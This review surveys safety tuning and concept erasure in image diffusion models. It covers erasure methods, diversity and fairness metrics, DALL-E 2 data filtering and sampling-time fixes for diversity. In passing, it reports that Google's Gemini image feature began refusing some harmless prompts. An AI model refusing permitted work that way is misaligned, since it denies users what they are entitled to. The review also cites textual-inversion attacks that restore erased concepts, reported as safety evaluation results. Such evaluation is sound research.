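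Liu, Li and colleagues warn that tuning a generator with PickScore may make unsuitable images more common, even for harmless prompts, although they did not measure this. Their concern is PickScore's training data, which come from a website where people wrote their own prompts and chose between two images. The site's operators removed users who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, but many prompts for such images remained.

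## What has been measured after safety tuning

Researchers have tested many safety-tuned image generators on harmless prompts and found that these models often follow the prompts less well than their base models do. None of the studies described below measured how much the images for one harmless prompt vary from seed to seed, so their evidence on variety is indirect. The evidence also differs between tuning methods, because the methods change different parts of the generator.

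### Erasing a concept in the denoising network

At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, write the usual way of combining the two predictions as

ε̃ = ε_without + γ · (ε_with − ε_without),

where γ is the guidance strength. The difference in brackets steers the image towards the prompt. One way to erase the concept "dog" is to train the network until its prediction for "a dog" resembles its prediction without a prompt. The difference then shrinks towards zero, and the generator draws more or less anything.

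Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this guidance-based avoidance. Their main example is ESD, a widely used method that fine-tunes either the whole denoising network or only the layers that read the prompt. They contrast it with destruction-based removal, which makes images of dogs themselves less likely. Gradient ascent does this by training the network to get worse at producing them. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the network to produce dogs more readily and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

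θ_new = θ_base − s · (θ_dog − θ_base),

where s is the strength of the edit. The prompt still steers a network edited in this way, so it tends to draw the nearest thing to a dog that it can still produce.

Both approaches alter weights that the generator also uses for harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues tested each method with textual inversion, an attack that searches for a text embedding that brings the erased concept back. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 66% of the attack's images after the lighter version of ESD, compared with 0.6% after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent removed the concept more thoroughly but did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% of images, compared with 71% after ESD.

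### Solving for new attention weights

The prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, matrices turn each word's embedding into vectors that the network uses at every position in the image. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new matrices directly, without training. They give the erased word the vectors of a replacement and change the vectors for a list of protected words as little as possible.

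The simplest edit of this kind has no protected words. To give the word c the output v with the smallest possible change to the matrix, the solution is

W_new = W + (v − Wc) cᵀ / ‖c‖².

The output for any other word e then shifts by

(v − Wc) · (c · e) / ‖c‖².

If e has the same length as c and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the output for e shifts half as far as the erased word's. If e is at right angles to c, its output doesn't change. The edit therefore affects related words most, and the protected list can only help with the words on it. A follow-up method, RECE, looks for embeddings that would still bring the concept back and repeats the edit for those.

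### Retraining the text encoder

A third group of methods leaves the denoising network alone and retrains the text encoder. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the common goal with pairs of prompts. If p_u is an unsafe prompt, p_s its safe counterpart, T₀ the original encoder and T_θ the retrained one, training pushes T_θ(p_u) towards T₀(p_s). The methods differ mainly in their targets:

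- Safe-CLIP uses safe counterparts written for the purpose.
- SafeR-CLIP uses safe prompts that are already close by.
- DES uses a distant safe target and also neutralises the embedding of the word "nudity".
- Adv-Unlearn steers unsafe prompts towards neutral images and trains against attacks.

This design limits how variety can be lost. The random noise enters the denoising network, which hasn't changed. After tuning, a prompt produces the images that the network would have produced before for a different embedding. The network can still produce every mode it could before, but the new embedding may lead to fewer of them. Several unsafe prompts may also share one safe target, which reduces variety across those prompts on purpose.

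To protect harmless prompts, most of these methods add a loss that compares each prompt's new embedding with its old one:

L = 1 − (1/B) · Σ_i cos( T_θ(p_i), T₀(p_i) ),

where B is the number of harmless prompts in a training batch. Yousaf and colleagues object that this checks every prompt separately and ignores the distances between prompts. An invented example shows how much it can miss. Suppose the embeddings of "two cups" and "three cups" are 10 degrees apart, and tuning moves each of them 3 degrees towards the other. The loss is only 0.0014, but the cosine distance between the two prompts falls by 84%.

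### The usual measurements

Yousaf and colleagues list the measures of image quality and prompt match used to evaluate twelve earlier safety methods. Ten were evaluated with both FID and CLIPScore, SalUn with only FID, and SafeR-CLIP with only CLIPScore. FID combines quality and variety in one score, and CLIPScore is calculated for each image separately, so neither isolates the diversity of images generated from the same prompt.

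Other studies report how well the tuned model still draws neighbouring concepts. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) gives the CLIP score, accuracy and KID (a metric related to FID) for each neighbour. In one of its tests, erasing the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat with a standard squared-error loss lowered accuracy from 100% to 70% for Snoopy, but only from 80% to 77% for Salvador Dalí's style.

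LPIPS appears in this literature, but usually as same-seed LPIPS. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) lists it under "preservation" and treats lower values as better. When ESD erased ten celebrities at once, the score was 0.66, which is a large change but not necessarily a loss of variety. The "diversified" in the paper's proposed "diversified unlearning" refers to the training prompts, not the variety of the images.

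*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), whose method edits the text encoder, avoids FID partly because of doubts that it reflects diversity. It also rejects using LPIPS to measure distance from the original model, on the grounds that the proper reference is a model retrained without the unwanted concept. Retraining such a model is impractical, but the original model is a reasonable reference for harmless prompts.

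### Errors that FID and CLIPScore understate

Yousaf and colleagues tested safety methods with TIFA, a benchmark that turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be whether there are dogs, what breed they are and how many there are. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The researchers generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a language model that can process images answered the questions.

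The safety measure is the share of prompts that produced an image flagged by a nudity detector. The last column averages this share over four sets of attack prompts and one set of ordinary prompts for sexual content.

| Method | Part changed | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| RECE | Attention weights | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
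| SLD | None (steers during sampling) | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| Adv-Unlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

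DES is the clearest example of the paper's "illusion of high utility". Its FID is better than the base model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. On questions about food, TIFA fell by 13 points, from 84.1 to 71.1. CLIPScore was about the same for every category of question, so it did not show that food had the largest drop.

The word "illusion" fits FID better than it fits CLIPScore. CLIPScore ranks the models in the table in the same order as TIFA, except for a tie between DES and SLD. It understates the damage and doesn't show which prompts are affected, but badly damaged models still score lower than well-preserved ones.

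### Prompts that move closer together

The researchers looked for the cause in the text encoder. They gave it B harmless prompts, scaled each embedding z_i to length 1 and measured the average squared distance from the mean embedding z̄:

S = (1/B) · Σ_i ‖z_i − z̄‖².

The spread ratio R is S for the tuned encoder divided by S for the original one. Since all the embeddings have length 1, S is (B − 1)/B times the average cosine distance between two prompts. A ratio of 0.80 therefore means that this average distance is 20% smaller after tuning.

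The second measure checks whether each prompt has kept its neighbours. If N₀ is the set of the K closest prompts under the original encoder and N_θ the same set under the tuned one, the overlap is

J = |N₀ ∩ N_θ| / |N₀ ∪ N_θ|,

the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either. With K = 5, a prompt that keeps four neighbours scores 4/6 = 0.67, and one that keeps three scores 3/7 = 0.43.

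Methods with a higher spread ratio also had higher TIFA scores. DES had a ratio of 0.80 and a score of 71.6, Adv-Unlearn had a ratio of 0.72 and a score of 63.1, and Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP followed the same trend. Within DES, the categories that shrank most also lost the most accuracy, and food had the lowest ratio, 0.68. Across the categories, the drop in TIFA score had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Yousaf and colleagues call the combination of shrinking and reshuffling "semantic collapse", a term that other authors use for images whose content has become unrecognisable.

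These correlations are calculated across only eleven categories. With that many independent points, a correlation of −0.86 has a 95% interval from about −0.54 to −0.96, but the categories aren't fully independent, because one prompt can supply questions for several of them. Heavier retraining might also cause both the shrinking and the errors without one causing the other.

For variety, the more important limitation is that S measures the spread of prompts. It has the same form as a mean pairwise distance between images, but it is calculated without any images. Suppose the encoder gives "two cups" and "three cups" nearly the same embedding. The generator might then draw two cups from some seeds and three from others, whichever prompt it gets. The TIFA score falls, but the images for each prompt become more varied. If the generator always draws two cups, the TIFA score also falls, and the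 images for each prompt may be as varied as before or less so. The spread ratio could be the same in both cases.

The study's TIFA scores can't show differences in within-prompt diversity, because it used one image per prompt. Adding seeds wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since TIFA's questions cover the details a prompt specifies, while within-prompt diversity mostly concerns the details it leaves open. A generator could produce the same three golden retrievers on the same lawn from every seed and still get a perfect TIFA score.

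### SAGE

Yousaf and colleagues propose a remedy called SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), which adds two terms to the training of DES. The first is

L_spread = max(0, S₀ − S_θ),

where S₀ and S_θ are the spreads under the original and the tuned encoder. It penalises shrinking and ignores expansion. The second term looks at pairs of prompts that were close neighbours under the original encoder. It equals 1 minus the correlation between their old and new similarities, so it is small if the pairs that used to be most alike still are.

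Preserving the old neighbourhoods also risks preserving unsafe associations. The researchers therefore add the embedding of "nudity" to every tuned embedding before calculating the new similarities. In a smaller test without this step, the average share of unsafe images was 4.3% instead of 1.1%, and on the Ring-A-Bell attack prompts it was 14.0% instead of 2.8%.

| Added to DES | TIFA | CLIPScore | Unsafe images |
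|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| Spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| Neighbour term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

SAGE recovered most of the accuracy that DES lost, at almost the same level of safety. It brought the spread ratio back to 0.96 and the food score to 83.5. This is better evidence that spread affects accuracy than the correlations are, because the researchers changed the spread deliberately and accuracy rose. However, the neighbour term alone gave the highest TIFA score, so the overall spread can't be the whole explanation.

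SAGE's result was weaker on the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.7 and still left 12.2% unsafe images. SAGE applies only to methods that retrain the text encoder. It preserves distances between prompts, but there is no direct evidence that it preserves variety among images generated from the same prompt with different seeds.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

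Vice and colleagues measured a different kind of movement. They asked a language model for harmless phrases close to each type of unsafe content, ten per type, and got many figures of speech such as "burning desire" and "shooting for the stars". They then compared each phrase's embedding x with U, the embedding that stands for no guidance at all:

Δ = cos(x, U) − cos(x̂, Û),

where the hats mark the edited model. For methods that edit the denoising network, they compared generated images instead of text embeddings. Some harmless concepts moved up to 32% closer to the unguided state. In one example, a model tuned with Safe-CLIP often left out the meat and the knife when asked for a chef slicing meat.

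Weakening a prompt's influence doesn't necessarily reduce variety. A generator can draw almost anything without a prompt, so if safety tuning makes it treat a harmless phrase more like an empty prompt, its pictures could become more varied, but many wouldn't match the phrase.

Erasure can also attach a description to the wrong object, which researchers call attribute leakage. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used prompts that name an erased object with an attribute and a second object without one. In one example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. They tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the images with four recognition models.

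| Share of images | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Second object takes on the attribute | 35–36% | 52–62% |
| Concepts to be kept appear correctly | about 92% | 53–68% |
| Erased concepts still appear | 92–93% | 23–35% |

The damage was greatest for concepts similar to the erased one. For instance, whichever method was used to erase "blue couch", the resulting model could not draw a blue chair.

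Leakage changes what the pictures show, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether they became more alike. If the second object takes on the attribute in 36% of a prompt's images, two random images differ in this respect 46% of the time. At 60%, they differ 48% of the time. Diversity would really narrow only for prompts where the second object came to have the attribute in nearly all the images.

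### Where observers saw repetition

The most direct signs of lost variety come from researchers who looked at the pictures. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how well each model combined objects, colours, numbers and positions in harmless prompts. The table shows seven of the methods. Its second column gives the share of 200 nudity-related prompts on which erasure succeeded.

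| Method | Nudity removed | Change in composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | – | 17.87 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
| ADV (adversarial training) | 100% | −36.6% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | 73.11 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues report mode collapse for SalUn and Scissorhands, whose images repeatedly had the same plain backgrounds, such as brick walls. EraseDiff tended to place a generic figure in the centre regardless of the prompt. These patterns appeared across several seeds.

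This makes a loss of variety on harmless prompts likely for the three most damaging methods, although the researchers judged it by eye and didn't score it. After Scissorhands or EraseDiff, the generator drew a single requested object correctly about 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the base model, so a developer would reject these models for other reasons. There is little evidence here about the other methods. For ACE, which removed nearly all the nudity and kept its average composition score, the study reports no sign of repetition, but the researchers didn't check for subtler losses, such as a narrower range of poses.

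Lu and colleagues also compared images of the erased concepts themselves across seeds, generating 25 images per concept at different strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method often produced one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced more varied images. This fits the paper's distinction between removal and avoidance. They again relied on example images, though, and the finding matters for ordinary prompts only if the same tendency spreads to neighbouring concepts.

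### A method designed to keep variety

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, treat diversity on harmless prompts as a requirement for erasure. They start from the probability p₀(x | y) that the base model draws image x for prompt y, and aim for

p*(x | y) = p₀(x | y) · exp( −β E(x) ) / Z(y),

where E(x) measures how strongly the image shows the unwanted concept, β sets the strength of erasure and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum for reward tuning with a KL penalty, with −E as the reward and the strength β in place of 1 divided by the penalty weight.

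TILDE calculates E from the CLIP similarity between the image and short descriptions of the concept, and sets it to exactly zero below a threshold. Images below the threshold therefore all have the same E and keep their relative probabilities from the base model. If a prompt originally gave 50% unwanted images, 30% of one harmless kind and 20% of another, complete erasure would leave the harmless kinds at 60% and 40%. Ordinary reward maximisation does not necessarily preserve that ratio.

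In a test that erased the cartoon character Pikachu, George and colleagues replaced their training method with DDPO, which only maximises the reward. Erasure was almost as strong, at 98% instead of 99%, but accuracy on unrelated prompts fell from 88% to 33%. They take this as confirmation that their method prevents mode collapse. The result doesn't confirm that, because a collapsed model that drew one correct picture for each prompt would keep its accuracy. The drop shows that more of the pictures were wrong, but not whether they became more alike.

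TILDE's evaluation also includes FADE, which compares the tuned model with one trained without the unwanted concept. It adds the KL divergences in both directions:

FADE = E_retain[ log( p_retain / p_tuned ) ] + E_tuned[ log( p_tuned / p_retain ) ].

FADE's first term grows when the tuned model rarely produces images that the reference model produces often, so losing a mode raises the score. This makes FADE more sensitive to missing modes than an accuracy score is. But a change of style also raises the score, so FADE, like FID, can't distinguish missing modes from other changes.

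### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports pairwise LPIPS, a Vendi score or recall for harmless prompts before and after safety tuning. Developers may have measured these for their own models. Without these figures, the size of the effect is unknown, and so is its direction for the milder methods.

Researchers could start with existing images. Saha and colleagues generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, using the same seeds before and after erasure, which gives six pairs per prompt and about 30,000 pairs per model. George and colleagues generated eight images per prompt, which gives 28 pairs. Scoring these sets would take little compute compared with training a model. But Saha and colleagues erased everyday objects, and TILDE's main results concern objects, characters and styles, so a study of safety tuning would still need models with nudity or violence erased.

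The comparison should cover at least one method from each family, since their mechanisms may affect diversity differently. Getting a precise estimate is unlikely to be difficult. If the change in pairwise LPIPS has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, 400 prompts are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.01.

Prompt match needs measuring on the same images, because weaker guidance can raise a diversity score:

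| Diversity within prompts | Prompt match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | The model still follows prompts but has lost variety |
| Lower | Lower | Different seeds lead to the same wrong picture |
| Higher | Lower | The prompt has less influence on the image |
| Unchanged | Lower | The model makes new errors but varies as much as before |

Researchers could fill in the second column by running a question-based test such as TIFA on every seed. They could also use the results to exclude incorrect images from the diversity score.

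## Whether a safer model must be less varied

A short calculation shows how much variety an image generator must lose through safety tuning, but the existing studies can't show how much it actually loses on harmless prompts.

### An ideal safety constraint

Suppose a base model draws three modes for some prompt. Two are safe and make up 40% of the images each, and the third is unsafe and makes up 20%. An ideal tuned model never draws the unsafe mode and keeps the other two in their original proportion:

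p*(x) = p₀(x) / S if image x is safe, and 0 if it is unsafe.

Here p₀(x) is the base model's probability for image x, and S is the share of its images that are safe, 0.8 in this case. The probability of each safe mode therefore rises from 40% to 50%.

The effective number of modes falls from 2.87 to 2.0, a 30% drop, even though both safe modes remain and are still equally common. If images from different modes are at distance 1 and images from the same mode at distance 0, the mean pairwise distance falls from 0.64 to 0.50. The tuning is meant to cause this loss. If researchers score only the safe images, the base model also has 2.0 effective modes, so the tuning has not reduced diversity among safe images.

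Of all the models that never produce an unsafe image, this one stays closest to the base model. For any such model p,

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p ‖ p*) − log S.

The last term is the same for all of them, so the total is smallest when p equals p*. The minimum is −log 0.8 = 0.22 here. For a harmless prompt, S is 1 and the minimum is 0, which means that ideal safety tuning would change nothing at all. Safety alone therefore doesn't require any loss of variety among safe images. (The exponential formula for reward tuning leads to the same target if all safe images have equal rewards and unsafe ones have extremely low rewards.)

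Removing unsafe images can raise a diversity score. If an unsafe mode makes up 80% of the images and two safe modes make up 10% each, removing the unsafe mode raises the effective number of modes from 1.90 to 2.0. A rise or fall in the overall score is therefore hard to interpret on prompts that often produce unsafe images.

Researchers should measure diversity on benign prompts and count only safe images. They also need the same number of images from each model, so if 10 of the base model's 50 are unsafe, they should compare the remaining 40 with 40 safe ones from the tuned model.

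### How tuning loses safe variety

Safety tuning can miss this ideal in several ways. First, the safety score may also rank the safe images. Suppose a base model given the prompt "a person at the beach" draws people in coats half the time and people in swimwear the other half. A detector gives the coat images a safety score of 0.99 and the swimwear images 0.95. Both are safe, but maximising the score with a KL penalty of strength 0.02 changes the split from 50/50 to 88/12. Giving every image above a threshold the same reward, as TILDE does, would keep the split at 50/50.

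Variety also disappears when many prompts lead to one substitute. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives a common training loss for concept erasure:

L = ‖ε_θ(c_e) − ε₀(c_a)‖² + ‖ε_θ(c_p) − ε₀(c_p)‖².

Here ε₀ and ε_θ are the noise predictions of the original and the tuned network. The first term pulls the prediction for the erased concept c_e towards the prediction for a neutral anchor c_a, for example from "Barack Obama" to "a man". The second term keeps the predictions for protected prompts c_p unchanged.

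If ten men's names are all mapped to the anchor "a man", the name in the prompt no longer affects the picture. Variety across the ten prompts collapses, but diversity within each prompt, measured by pairwise LPIPS, may rise for every name, because "a man" can have many faces and a named person has only one. This result is intended for the erased names, but it is an avoidable loss if related harmless prompts also start to produce the anchor.

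The third cause is damage to related concepts. "Man" and "woman" have overlapping embeddings because both involve faces and bodies, so erasing one makes the model worse at drawing the other. In the beach example, erasing nudity might also remove the swimwear and leave only the coats. A related side effect is attribute leakage, in which a second object takes on a description meant for the erased one.

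### Filtering the training data of DALL-E 2

One early case shows how a safety measure can change the balance of what a generator draws, although it involved filtering data before training rather than safety tuning. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it used to train DALL-E 2.

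OpenAI's engineers trained classifiers to find these images and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false positives. They reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

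Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which suggests that the filters removed more images of women. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

These figures alone can't explain the result for "a ceo". If the two words were equally common at first, the filters would change the ratio only from 50/50 to about 48/52. The filters may have shifted the ratio more in some contexts than in others, or the generator may have amplified the shift.

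OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its simplified example, the data are half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining data are two-thirds cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing categories by hand, the engineers trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of an image is

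w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier recognises only cats and dogs and is given equal numbers of images from both datasets, it assigns a dog image a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered data and a cat image about 43%. The corresponding weights are 1.5 and 0.75, so a dog image counts twice as much as a cat image.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes. In the example, the filter keeps 37.5% of all images, so every image it keeps is 2.67 times as common in the filtered data as in the original, whether it shows a cat or a dog. A perfect classifier would therefore give all of them the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

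With the weights, the drop in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" went from a 6% drop to a 1% rise. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words in one sentence, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the order that matches the earlier figures.) After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

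This is good evidence that the filters caused part of the imbalance and that developers can correct it without putting the unsafe images back. But caption words are only an indirect measure of what a model generates, and reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filters removed completely.

OpenAI's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* again points to sexualised images of women in some datasets and to biases that the filter may have learned. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter that uses CLIP to select image-text pairs for training. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data related to Western countries. A filter can therefore narrow the range of people in the data even if nobody designed it to remove unsafe content.

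### The range of people as a separate goal

OpenAI's reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered data. Even if it succeeded completely, the resulting model could still draw mostly male executives, because the model trained on unfiltered data did so too. Measuring whether tuning changed the range of people a generator shows therefore doesn't establish whether that range is fair.

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety* (2025), score fairness as one of three parts of safety, next to toxicity and privacy. They generate images from 236 neutral prompts about people, and a model called ImageGuard classifies each person by gender (two groups), age (four) and race (five). The fairness score is the normalised KL divergence from an even split over n groups:

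NKL = (log n − H(P)) / log n,

where H(P) is the entropy of the observed shares. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone belongs to one group. A 70/30 split between men and women scores 0.12, and a 90/10 split scores 0.53. It equals 1 minus the evenness score that *GRADE* uses for attributes such as the shape of a cookie.

The table gives results for five of the fifteen generators that Li and colleagues list. The effective number of racial groups, out of five, is 5^(1 − NKL), where NKL is the generator's score.

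| Generator | Gender score | Race score | Effective number of racial groups | Safe images on toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.286 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.090 | 0.288 | 3.1 | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.008 | 0.204 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Show-o | 0.394 | 0.538 | 2.1 | 55% |
| PixArt-α | 0.168 | 0.833 | 1.3 | 50% |

Safer generators did not show a narrower range of people. Across all fifteen generators, the correlation between the share of safe images and the race score is −0.41, so the safer ones were, if anything, slightly more even by race. With so few generators, this could easily be chance, and the generators differ in much more than safety.

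Li and colleagues also tested three concept-erasure methods and one steering method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The share of safe images rose from 53% to between 64% and 80%. They ran this test only on the toxicity prompts, so it doesn't show whether the methods changed the range of people in the images. Running the fairness prompts on the same models would show this.

An even overall split can also hide stereotypes. If a generator draws every nurse as a woman and every executive as a man, pooling equal numbers of nurse and executive images gives a perfect gender score of 0. As with other measures of variety, researchers need to calculate the score for each prompt separately.

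Google had the opposite problem in 2024, when its Gemini app showed a range of people where the prompt called for a specific group. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and to show a range of people. The second aim makes sense for prompts such as "football players", but the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range is clearly wrong, including some about particular historical settings. The model also began refusing some harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

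Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the image model's weights or another part of the system, so the case is weak evidence about safety tuning in the narrow sense. But it shows that more variety isn't always better. For "a white veterinarian with a dog", a correct set of images gets the worst possible race score. An even split is a reasonable target only if the prompt leaves the attribute open, so a fairness test needs neutral prompts.

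### Why LPIPS misses both problems

LPIPS averages differences over all positions in an image, and a person's face often fills only a small part of it. Suppose faces take up 5% of the frame in pictures of an executive in an office, and at those positions a man and a woman differ by 0.2 more than two men do. The LPIPS distance between a picture of a man and one of a woman is then only about 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 higher than between two pictures of men. In a large set with equal numbers of men and women, about half the pairs are mixed, so average pairwise LPIPS is about 0.005 higher than for a set of men only.

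A tuned model could therefore stop drawing women without a noticeable drop in pairwise LPIPS. The score could even rise if the office furniture became slightly more varied. LPIPS also doesn't use the prompt, so if a model wrongly added a range of people to a scene where they made no sense, the score would rise slightly and the error would count as an improvement. DreamSim responds more to foreground objects, but it doesn't use the prompt either.

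To detect these problems, researchers have to count attributes directly and choose a target for each prompt. That choice is partly a matter of values. OpenAI used the unfiltered data as its target and T2ISafety uses an even split, while others might prefer the real share of each group in a profession. A model that draws 80% men both before and after tuning meets OpenAI's standard but scores 0.28 on T2ISafety's. The automatic labels are also imperfect. ImageGuard sorts everyone into two genders and five races, and its F1 score for fairness, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.87.

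### Erasing concepts with varied prompts

*A Concept is More Than a Word* addresses the damage that erasing one concept does to others. Most erasure methods define the unwanted concept by one keyword, which covers only part of it and overlaps with related concepts. "Diversified unlearning" uses a set of prompts that put the concept in different contexts, and adds the same context to the anchor, the concept that replaces it. For example, training moves the model's output for "Barack Obama waving" towards its output for "a man waving", instead of using only "Barack Obama" and "a man".

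A language model writes the contexts, and the researchers keep only prompts that reliably produce the concept across several seeds. Most of the erasure methods they tested use 20 prompts per concept. With UCE, adding whole contexts would also erase words such as "waving", so the researchers instead mix 0.1% of other embeddings into the embedding of the erased word.

The researchers added this technique to five erasure methods and used them to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted exposed body parts in 4,703 images and measured FID on ordinary captions. The unmodified generator had 743 detections and an FID of 14.04.

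| Erasure method | Detections, one keyword | Detections, varied prompts | FID, one keyword | FID, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 377 | 212 | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| AP | 355 | 172 | 14.71 | 14.21 |
| AGE | 300 | 244 | 14.41 | 13.82 |
| UCE | 253 | 196 | 14.85 | 14.87 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 14.63 | 16.02 |

With the technique, ESD, AP and AGE removed more nudity and their CLIPScores rose, so stronger erasure doesn't always mean more damage. UCE also removed more nudity, but its CLIPScore fell from 31.27 to 29.30, and ACE became slightly worse on both measures. The technique therefore helps the weaker methods most. Very detailed contexts made it less effective. When the researchers erased the actor Henry Cavill, prompts with several people and a full scene worked less well than simpler ones, probably because the scene drew attention away from the actor.

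In the test that erased ten celebrities at once, the researchers checked the images of fifteen others. Varied prompts lowered LPIPS for all five methods, for example from 0.79 to 0.68 for AP, which means the other celebrities' images changed less.

This remedy is a form of safety tuning, so the tests apply to safety-tuned models, but none of the tests measured how much the images for one prompt vary. The technique may well preserve variety, since the substitutes for "waving" and "smiling" stay different from each other, but this is a guess until someone scores the images from several seeds.

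### Recovering variety at sampling time

Other researchers leave the weights alone and try to get more varied pictures from a finished model. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, do this by changing the starting noise:

1. Draw random noise for four images and generate them from the same prompt.
2. Score the four images for diversity as a set and for quality one by one.
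3. Calculate how small changes in the noise would raise these scores, and adjust the noise accordingly.
4. Repeat until the set reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

Without a further limit, the noise could drift away from anything the model met in training. The method therefore includes a term that keeps the length r of each noise array near its usual value:

K = (d − 1) · log r − r²/2.

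K is highest when the length r is √(d − 1), where d is the number of values in the array. For 16,384 values, r is about 128.

Most of the adjustment affected the coarse patterns in the noise, which influence the picture's layout. Harrington and colleagues therefore tried starting from "pink" noise, which has stronger coarse patterns than ordinary noise. This raised DreamSim diversity for the generator FLUX.1 schnell from 0.307 to 0.362 without optimisation.

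Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, change the network's internal features instead. They generate eight images together and, during the early denoising steps, push the features of the images apart in one of the network's first blocks. If h_i is the feature vector of image i, each update lowers

G = log( average over i, j of exp( sim(h_i, h_j) / τ ) ),

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. G is large when some of the images have very similar features. Pushing features apart can also produce distorted pictures, so the method passes the new features through the same block again and mixes the two results. The second pass moves the features back towards values that the network normally produces.

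Both studies compare the same generator with and without the remedy. The last column gives the HPSv2 preference score.

| Generator and method | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, random noise | 0.262 | 2.00 of 4 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 0.457 | 4.00 of 4 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, random noise | 0.307 | 2.01 of 4 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 0.446 | 2.75 of 4 | 0.293 |
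| FLUX.1-dev, random noise | 0.27 | 2.77 of 8 | 0.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev, feature self-guidance | 0.40 | 3.57 of 8 | 0.29 |

The perfect Vendi score for SDXL-Turbo overstates its diversity, because Harrington and colleagues optimised the noise for a closely related score calculated from the same embeddings. The DreamSim result is a fairer test. Noise optimisation is also slow, taking up to 150 iterations of about 0.35 seconds each for SDXL-Turbo. Feature self-guidance only increased generation time from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds.

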